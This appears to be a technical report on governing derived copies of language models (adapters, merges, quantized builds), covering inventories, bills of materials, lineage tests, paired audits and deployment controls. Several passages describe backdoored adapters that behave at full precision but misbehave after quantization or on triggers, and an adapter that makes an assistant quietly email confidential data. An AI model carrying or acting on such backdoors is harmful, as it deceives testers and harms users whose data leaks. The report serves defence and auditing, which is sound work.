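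One of the mismatched adapters the researchers studied was built for Llama-3 rather than Llama-3.1. The two models have the same shape, so the adapter loaded normally. When the researchers added it to their merge of four adapters, the maths score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Its changes to the weights were nearly three times as large as the largest among the other four, so size may explain part of the drop. On ten short prompts, it changed the next-token probabilities no more than legitimate adapters did. Of the checks they ran, the researchers detected the mismatch only by checking the adapter's declared base model.

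A model registry is a company's catalogue of model versions. The insurer controls its registry, so it can require complete entries and compute digests when somebody uploads a file. But an engineer can bypass the registry by starting a server from an ordinary folder, so the registry is reliable evidence of what is running only if servers cannot load files from anywhere else.

### Bills of materials

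A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are two widely used formats. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with digests and a section for ancestors and variants. SPDX 3.0 has an AI package type, a list of hyperparameters and a way to mark one package as the descendant of another. In either format, the insurer can list the base, the adapters and the quantized build as separate components and link them. Both formats can also record quantization as a build step, with its inputs and settings.

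CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0 have no dedicated fields for adapter scaling, merge order or the precision of each matrix. The insurer can put these details in general-purpose fields, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them unless the two companies agree on names.

Liu and Tsai describe a more specific proposal, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. It records digests of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. But neither that draft nor the other specifications they examined require a link between a quantized file and the calibration file used to produce it.

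Official guidance is more general still. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) sets out voluntary minimum elements for AI systems. They include each model's name, identifier, version, producer and digest, along with its tokenizer and the software needed to run it. The working group also includes lineage in a model's description, such as the model it was fine-tuned from.

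The guidance has no element specifically for adapters or quantization. The insurer could reasonably list its claims adapter as a system component and give its digest, but it could also fill in the model section with details of the base model alone. If it rents a model and has no access to the file, under the guidance it should give the digest as unknown. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the document is expected to change as AI develops.

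In July, the US agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published the more general *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian partner, ASD's ACSC (2026), says that these elements apply to all software and that AI systems may need additional ones.

Software can generate a bill of materials from a model's public page, but the bill will have the same gaps as the page. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) uses those gaps to measure how well publishers document their models, and deliberately leaves missing fields empty. The insurer needs those fields filled, so it should generate its bills from the files and launch settings and use public pages only for the source.

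### What a signature proves

The publisher's software signs a model by computing a digest of every file and signing the list of digests with a secret key. A user can then verify the signature and recompute the digests. If both checks pass, the files are unchanged since someone with the key signed them. The signature doesn't show that the model behaves well, because a publisher can also sign an adapter that has a backdoor.

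A signature on the base model also doesn't cover copies that other people make from it. Suppose Meta signs its 16-bit weights and a volunteer publishes a 4-bit build. The volunteer can sign the build too, but Liu and Tsai point out that this second signature doesn't prove the build came from Meta's weights. The volunteer could have changed the weights before quantizing them.

Liu and Tsai propose that the volunteer sign a list of all the inputs, including the settings and calibration file, so that anyone can repeat the quantization and compare digests. A mismatch proves that the published file isn't what the volunteer claimed only if the process always gives the same bytes. Otherwise, the mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as a different compiler, which is another reason to record the build environment.

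Repeating the quantization still can't detect a harmful original. Liu and Tsai mention attacks in which someone prepares the full-precision weights so that ordinary quantization triggers harmful behaviour. Someone who quantized those weights honestly would reproduce the harmful build exactly, and every digest would match.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model, and that attackers can exploit shared services that merge models or convert their formats. In one scenario that would particularly worry the insurer, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to do well in insurance, removes important safety features, and trains it to pass safety benchmarks but misbehave when specific triggers appear.

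OWASP describes some of its scenarios as real attacks, including one on a conversion service. It doesn't say this about the adapter scenarios, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what has happened. OWASP recommends a signed inventory, suppliers whose identity the user can verify, and checks of signatures and digests. These measures would catch a file swapped after release. They wouldn't help if an attacker infiltrated the supplier and altered the adapter before release, which is another of OWASP's scenarios.

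### Finding unlisted copies

The insurer's first inventory will probably be incomplete, because engineers make copies for experiments and forget them. The quickest way to find the copies that matter is to query every running server. vLLM's `parent` and `root` fields and SGLang's launch arguments show which files to look for. The engineer should repeat the query regularly, because an adapter loaded at runtime disappears from the list after a restart.

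She then searches the company's storage, including container images and backups, for weight files and adapter configurations. Names are unreliable, so she computes each file's digest and compares it with the inventory. If the digest matches, the file is a copy of one already listed. Otherwise, the file's header can help identify it. For example, a GGUF header gives the precision of each matrix and may include the name of the calibration file.

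A merged adapter is the hardest to find because the file holds only the sum W + BA, and the base weights W and the adapter's update BA can't be recovered from the sum alone. An engineer who has the exact base can subtract it and examine the difference. After a merge at rank 16, the difference for each changed matrix should have rank 16 or less, apart from small rounding errors. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight independently, so it usually leaves a difference of higher rank.

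If she subtracts the wrong revision of the base, the result also contains every difference between that revision and the right one. If the insurer quantized the model after merging, the rounding errors may be larger than the adapter's changes. If it merged two adapters, she can see their combined effect but can't determine what each contributed without the original files.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

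When the engineer doesn't know which base to subtract, she can compare the file with several candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, does this without downloading whole models, by reading a sample of the weights. The sampled positions depend only on the layer, the type of matrix and its size, so the tool can compare two models with matching shapes number by number. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

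In the main test, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but the test was small. Even if the pairs were independent, a tool that raises false alarms on 2% of unrelated pairs would raise none in 107 about 12% of the time.

The tool is less good at showing how someone changed the parent. At 4 bits and below, rounding and light fine-tuning can change the weights by similar amounts. The tool also doesn't unpack GPTQ or AWQ files, so it could examine only the parts of the insurer's October build that weren't packed. In the one GPTQ case tested, such parts were enough to rank the true parent first, but the tool gave no verdict.

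modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merged model if the user supplies the likely ingredients. It solves

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where y is the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the shared base, and x₁, x₂ and so on the samples from the candidates. Each β estimates how strongly a candidate contributed. For one public merge with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The insurer could try the same approach by applying each adapter it knows about to the base and using the results as candidates. But a missing ingredient can make the answer misleading. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool gave a weight of 0.44 to one of its grandparents.

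Somebody who wants to hide a copy's origin can shuffle the units inside a layer without changing the model's outputs. A direct comparison of weights then fails because the numbers no longer line up. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying the matrices on either side of the shuffled units:

M = W_out · W_in

The shuffle rearranges the columns of W_out and the rows of W_in in the same way, so M does not change. Unrelated models can have similar values along the diagonal of M, so the method subtracts the diagonal's average from each entry on it, then compares the results layer by layer.

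Among models with about 30 million parameters, copies with merged adapters scored an average of 0.998 and quantized copies 0.999, while independently trained models averaged 0.003. Among public 7-billion-parameter models, two close descendants of Llama-2 scored above 0.99 and seven unrelated models scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. The method requires both sets of weights and works only if the two models have the same number of layers and width.

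A high score shows that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by comparing the two with a third related model. Suppose two fine-tuned models each moved the same distance from their parent, in unrelated directions. The directions from the parent to its two children form a right angle, while the directions from either child to the parent and to the other child are only 45 degrees apart. In this simple case, the parent is the model with the widest angle.

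If the insurer rents its model, it has no weights to compare, so it has to compare outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method by Nikolic and colleagues (2025) that measures how often a suspect model and a candidate parent predict the same next token, then checks whether they agree more than the candidate does with models known to be unrelated. Similar outputs don't prove that two models share weights, though. Thakur and Khoury trained new models to imitate existing ones, and the imitations' predictions became more like the originals', but the scores comparing their weights stayed near zero.

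## What should be tested before a copy is approved?

Before a copy may answer customers, the insurer should test the whole deployed combination of base model, adapters and precision. Separate test reports for the base model and the adapter don't show how the two behave together. Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model can remove most of the adapter's effect, two adapters can interfere with each other, and an adapter and a precision that each look harmless can fail together.

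Ferrara (2026) makes the same argument about regulation in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, but an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. A developer may evaluate a model at full precision and ship a build several times smaller. Precision labels don't solve this, because they understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases Ferrara examined. Ferrara wants every evaluation to name the deployed configuration, which would take very little effort.

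Ferrara also tested several open models at different precisions. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and still picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But when they were asked open questions, such as how a landlord should deal with tenants who pay late, about a quarter of their answers contained unprompted stereotypes, and this happened in all eight languages tested. The share stayed between about 24% and 27% at every level of compression, and Ferrara concedes that any link between more compression and more bias depends on which model judges the answers. The results are therefore weak evidence that quantization caused the stereotypes, but they are a good reason to test open questions in every language customers use.

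### Tampering that appears only after quantization

Testing the quantized copy also matters for security, because someone can tamper with a model or an adapter so that it passes tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. Kadadekar cites a demonstration on whole models by Egashira and colleagues (2024). *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack with adapters alone, on unchanged base models.

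The researchers' adapters moderated content, labelled the sentiment of financial text or chose which function a program should call. At full precision, the tampered adapters made the attacker's chosen error at a rate within 1.4 percentage points of the rate for untampered ones. On five kinds of 4-bit base, they made it on 48% to 100% of the targeted inputs. This shows that tests of the full-precision model aren't enough to approve a quantized copy. The researchers built these adapters themselves, so the result doesn't show that any are in circulation.

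The remedy they proposed is a paired audit. The tester prepares questions with known correct answers and sorts them into groups, usually by the correct answer. The same adapter answers every question twice, once on the full-precision base and once on the quantized base that the company will deploy, with identical prompts and no random sampling. For each group, the tester calculates

H = (answers right at full precision but wrong after quantization) / (questions in the group)

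and rejects the copy if H exceeds the group's tolerance in any group. A reply in the wrong format counts as wrong.

Suppose the adapter gets 50 of 60 questions right at full precision and 47 right after quantization. If nine answers went from right to wrong and six went from wrong to right, H is 9/60, or 15%, and the copy fails at a tolerance of 12.5%. The six improvements don't offset the nine new errors, so a team that compared only the totals would see a drop of three and miss the problem.

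Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the audit on 100 batches of questions, with 60 questions per group. The audit rejected the tampered adapter every time in 14 of the 15 pairings of task and quantization method, and 99 times in the remaining one. It rejected the honest adapter in only two pairings, 4% of the time in one and 1% in the other.

These results depend on the tolerances. The moderation task had a tolerance of 12.5%, but the other two had 50%, so half the answers in a group could go wrong before the audit rejected anything. The limit may be this loose partly because ordinary rounding also causes errors. With two of the methods, the honest finance adapter's score fell from about 96% to 79%. In some builds outside the audit experiment, the tampered finance and function adapters changed fewer than half of the targeted decisions, so they might have passed the audit.

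A tight tolerance can flag a copy that nobody has tampered with, because H also counts changes caused by rounding and random sampling. On Kaya's borderline prompts, 4-bit rounding and random sampling together changed about 18% of judged results. If half of those changes are for the worse, H will be about 9% without any tampering, and a group of 60 will exceed the 12.5% tolerance about 17% of the time.

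The audit has other limits:

- Li, Zhu and colleagues tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with short, structured answers. The insurer's assistant writes free text, so somebody would have to decide what counts as a wrong reply.
- The questions have to include the affected subject. If tampering changed only the answers about burst pipes, and 3 of the 60 questions in a group were about burst pipes, H would rise by at most 5 points.
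- An adapter that misbehaves equally at both precisions passes, because the audit counts only new errors.
- The tester has to run the full-precision model, and a company may have quantized it because it lacked the memory to do so.

### An approval procedure

The paired audit shows whether quantization made an adapter's answers worse. A full approval needs more:

1. Check where every file came from and compare its digest with the inventory.
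2. Scan the adapter's weights and probe it for hidden triggers.
3. Run the paired audit on the exact build that will go into service.
4. Compare the new combination with the approved one on task quality, refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals) and tool use. Include a control.
5. Judge the results against tolerances that the team wrote down before the tests.
6. Have somebody other than the copy's maker sign off, stating the permitted use and the test report.
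7. Add the combination's identifier to the list of approved copies, and restrict the servers to the digests on that list.

The source check can rule out many public adapters before testing. Aharon and colleagues accepted an adapter only if it declared exactly the right base model and its total change to the weights exceeded a minimum size. Only 6 of the 80 public adapters they sampled passed. Of four candidates for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two declared v0.1 or v0.2 as their base, and a check of size alone would have accepted both.

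The size check, which used a minimum of 1.0, finds adapters that do almost nothing. One adapter advertised for programming had a size of 0.02, while the four accepted Llama adapters ranged from 1.07 to 16.6. A company that tested the programming adapter would in effect have been testing the base model again. Aharon and colleagues report that any minimum from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same decisions, but a minimum above 1.07 would have excluded one of the four accepted adapters. They also stress that an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful.

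A scan of an adapter's weights can justify rejecting it, but passing the scan is not enough to approve it. Weight statistics that reveal backdoors on one base model may miss them on another, and the tampered moderation adapter had almost the same overall size as the untampered one (14.85 compared with 14.82).

Kadadekar recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel. A team that checks safety only when quality scores look suspicious will approve copies that keep their quality but no longer refuse harmful requests.

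A tester checking tool use has to read the model's tool calls as well as its replies. Red Hat, a vendor of software for running models, reproduced a demonstration in which an adapter made an assistant email confidential drug data to an outsider. The assistant still emailed a colleague correctly when asked, and its visible replies looked normal. The demonstration used a very small model and four prompts, so it shows only that such an adapter is possible. Red Hat recommends testing with prompts that contain confidential-looking data and with prompts that should lead to no tool call.

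As a control, the team can run the approved version twice to measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. If the team has turned off random sampling, the two runs may be identical, in which case an 8-bit build of the approved version is a better control.

The team should also keep its approval prompts separate from the prompts it used to choose settings. Aharon and colleagues used one set of maths problems for exploration, another for choosing the strength of each merge and a third for the final scores. One unusual setting gained 8.5 points on the small set used in the search, but on the full tests it didn't beat two simpler methods.

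### Setting tolerances

Before approving a copy, the team should check whether the test results rule out a harmful change. A common mistake is to approve it because the test found no significant difference. A test with 50 prompts will rarely find one, even if the copy is worse. Kadadekar makes a similar distinction, and notes that small percentage-point tolerances do not formally prove that two versions are equivalent.

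Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new version fails, c the number on which only the approved version fails, and n the number of prompts. An approximate 95% upper bound on the rise in failures is

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The copy passes if this bound is within the tolerance. In the invented results below, the insurer compared its October combination with the September one on 1,000 prompts per measure. The last four columns are in percentage points.

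| Measure | b | c | Rise | Rise in repeat run of September version | Upper bound | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about cover | 34 | 22 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 48 | 41 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70 | 31 | +3.9 | −0.2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Faulty tool calls | 6 | 5 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The October combination fails on two measures. Its over-refusals rose by more than the tolerance, and the repeat run suggests that this isn't noise. The measured rise in wrong advice is smaller than the tolerance and isn't significant (McNemar's test gives 2.6), but the true rise could be as high as 2.4 points, so the team hasn't shown that the copy is good enough.

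The number of prompts needed depends on the churn and the tolerance. The next table gives the number at which a copy with no real change passes 90% of the time.

| Tolerance | Prompts at 10% churn | Prompts at 20% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 340 | about 690 |
| 3 points | about 950 | about 1,900 |
| 2 points | about 2,100 | about 4,300 |

A copy with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent measures would pass all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴ = 0.66). Using about 50% more prompts would raise the chance of passing all four to 90%.

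For serious failures, such as sending a customer's medical details to somebody else, the team may want to see none in testing. Even then, the true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p = 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 relevant conversations a month would fail in about 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Rewordings of one question don't count as separate tests because they aren't independent.

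Losses that are each within the tolerance can add up over time. If each new version is 2 points worse than the last, the model will be 10 points worse than the original after five new versions. The insurer should therefore keep one old version as a fixed reference and compare every new version with it as well as with the previous one.

### The cost of testing every combination

One objection is that there are too many combinations to test. If the insurer has 12 adapters and runs each at 3 precisions, it has 36 combinations. If it also allows any two adapters to be used together, the 66 possible pairs add 198 more, for a total of 234.

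Testing a small model takes a manageable amount of computing time. With 4,000 prompts per combination and 300 tokens per reply, 36 combinations produce 43 million tokens. At the 971 tokens per second that Cai and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, this takes about 12 hours, and all 234 combinations take a little over three days. Human review takes longer. If a person spends one minute on each reply in a 1% sample, the 36 combinations take 24 hours of work and the 234 take 156. A much larger model, or one that reasons at length before answering, would need considerably more computing time.

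But the insurer doesn't need to test combinations it doesn't use. An allow-list names the combinations that may run and blocks the rest. If each of the 12 adapters runs at one precision and no service uses two adapters together, the list has 12 entries. Each entry has to be a whole combination, because separate lists of 12 approved adapters and 3 approved builds would permit all 36 combinations, including any that nobody tested.

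Risk tiers can reduce the work further. One possible division is:

| Use | Tests before approval |
|---|---|
| Staff use the output as a draft and check every line | Source check, scan and a few hundred prompts |
| Customers read the replies directly | Full procedure |
| The assistant can send email, make payments or change records | Full procedure, with more tool-use tests and a person reading a sample of the calls |

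Putting an 8-bit build in the lightest tier is reasonable if the insurer made the adapter itself, since 8-bit rounding has had little effect on refusals in published tests. It is riskier if the adapter was downloaded. In Li, Zhu and colleagues' study, tampered adapters on an 8-bit base still produced the attacker's chosen error on 12% to 16% of targeted inputs, compared with 0% to 7% for untampered ones.

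Kadadekar's index of refusal wording, mentioned earlier, is a screen for deciding which quantized builds need a direct safety test. This Refusal Template Stability Index uses four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals are spread over the openings, and their average length. The index is

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each φ is the change in one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w reflects how closely that feature tracked lost refusals in the study. A build below 0.10 counts as low risk.

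Kadadekar calibrated the index on data from one study, where it caught all ten dangerous builds. The result held when Kadadekar recalculated the weights leaving out one build at a time, but with only ten dangerous builds, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar says that anyone using the index elsewhere should recalibrate it first.

A simpler rule, testing every AWQ and GPTQ build and every build at 3 bits or below, would also have caught all ten in that data and left 22 builds untested, compared with 23 for the index. Like the index, that rule relies on hindsight. The index also requires a build's replies to harmful requests, which are most of what a direct refusal test needs, so it saves less work than it appears to. The insurer could use the index to decide which builds to test first, but not to skip the test.

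### What triggers a new approval

Li, Zhu and colleagues say the tester should repeat the paired audit whenever the deployment configuration changes. The same applies to the other tests, though a small change may justify running fewer of them.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained adapter, or a different scaling or merge order | Everything |
| New quantized build, even with the same label | Paired audit and comparison with the approved version |
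| Second adapter in the same combination | Everything, with both loaded |
| New prompt template, tokenizer or sampling settings | Comparison with the approved version, including tool use |
| New serving software, type of chip or KV cache precision | Control prompts first, then the full comparison if the results differ |
| New language, group of customers or tool | Tests for the new use |
| Incident, or a newly published attack on any component | Tests aimed at that fault |

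A repaired copy also counts as a new copy. Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained their tampered adapters on the quantized base with up to 256 trusted examples, which cut the average rate of the attacker's chosen error to 6% or less. Halving the adapter's strength was less reliable. On the finance task, it left the rate at 30% and lowered the score on ordinary inputs by 22 points. An insurer that found tampering would do better to discard the adapter than to repair it, since it would have no reason to trust the rest of the adapter's training.

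Most changes in the first five rows alter the combination identifier, so software can detect them. A new language or a newly published attack doesn't change the identifier, so the copy's owner has to watch for these. Returning to an older combination needs no new approval if it is still on the list for the same use, which is one reason to keep its files.

### Enforcing the list

The list has no effect if servers can load other files. In vLLM, the operator can name the approved adapters at launch with `--lora-modules` and leave runtime loading off. Red Hat warns that `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, which turns runtime loading on, often reaches production when somebody copies a configuration from a development server. Anyone who can reach the loading endpoint could then load an adapter, use it and unload it in three requests.

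Red Hat recommends checking for this setting when building a container image and again when deploying it, and blocking the deployment if the setting is present. It also suggests a rule that checks every cluster a company runs. In Red Hat's example, the rule only reports violations until the operator changes `inform` to `enforce`.

Red Hat also advises closing the serving port to everything except the company's gateway, the program that passes customers' requests to the model. The gateway should forward only ordinary requests, because the loading endpoint uses the same port. An operator who uses SGLang should also set a secret administrator's key to protect the endpoint for replacing weights.

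Red Hat's article promotes products the company sells to apply these rules. But the basic protections work without those products and need only a launch option, an unset variable and a network rule.

A folder path doesn't fix the folder's contents, although Red Hat's example describes an adapter path ending in `approved-v1.2.3` as pinned by digest. The insurer's launch script should compute the digests of the base weights, quantized build, adapter and template, compare them with the allow-list, and stop if any differ. The files should be on read-only storage so that nobody can replace them between the check and the load.

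### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU rules

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

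If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the category for the most advanced models) and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Training an ordinary adapter takes far less than a third of the computation used to train the base model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If a base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach a third. An adapter trained on 15 million tokens would use about one 300,000th of the computation needed for those 5 trillion. Quantization usually involves no training. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that its approach may change.

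Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes behaviour, since ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. The guidelines allow for this by calling the criterion indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" their modification uses more than a third of the original computation. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

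A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

The insurer would almost certainly stay below the threshold with its tone and claims adapters. It could still be the provider of an AI system because it builds the model into a service for customers. The Act sets separate requirements for systems.
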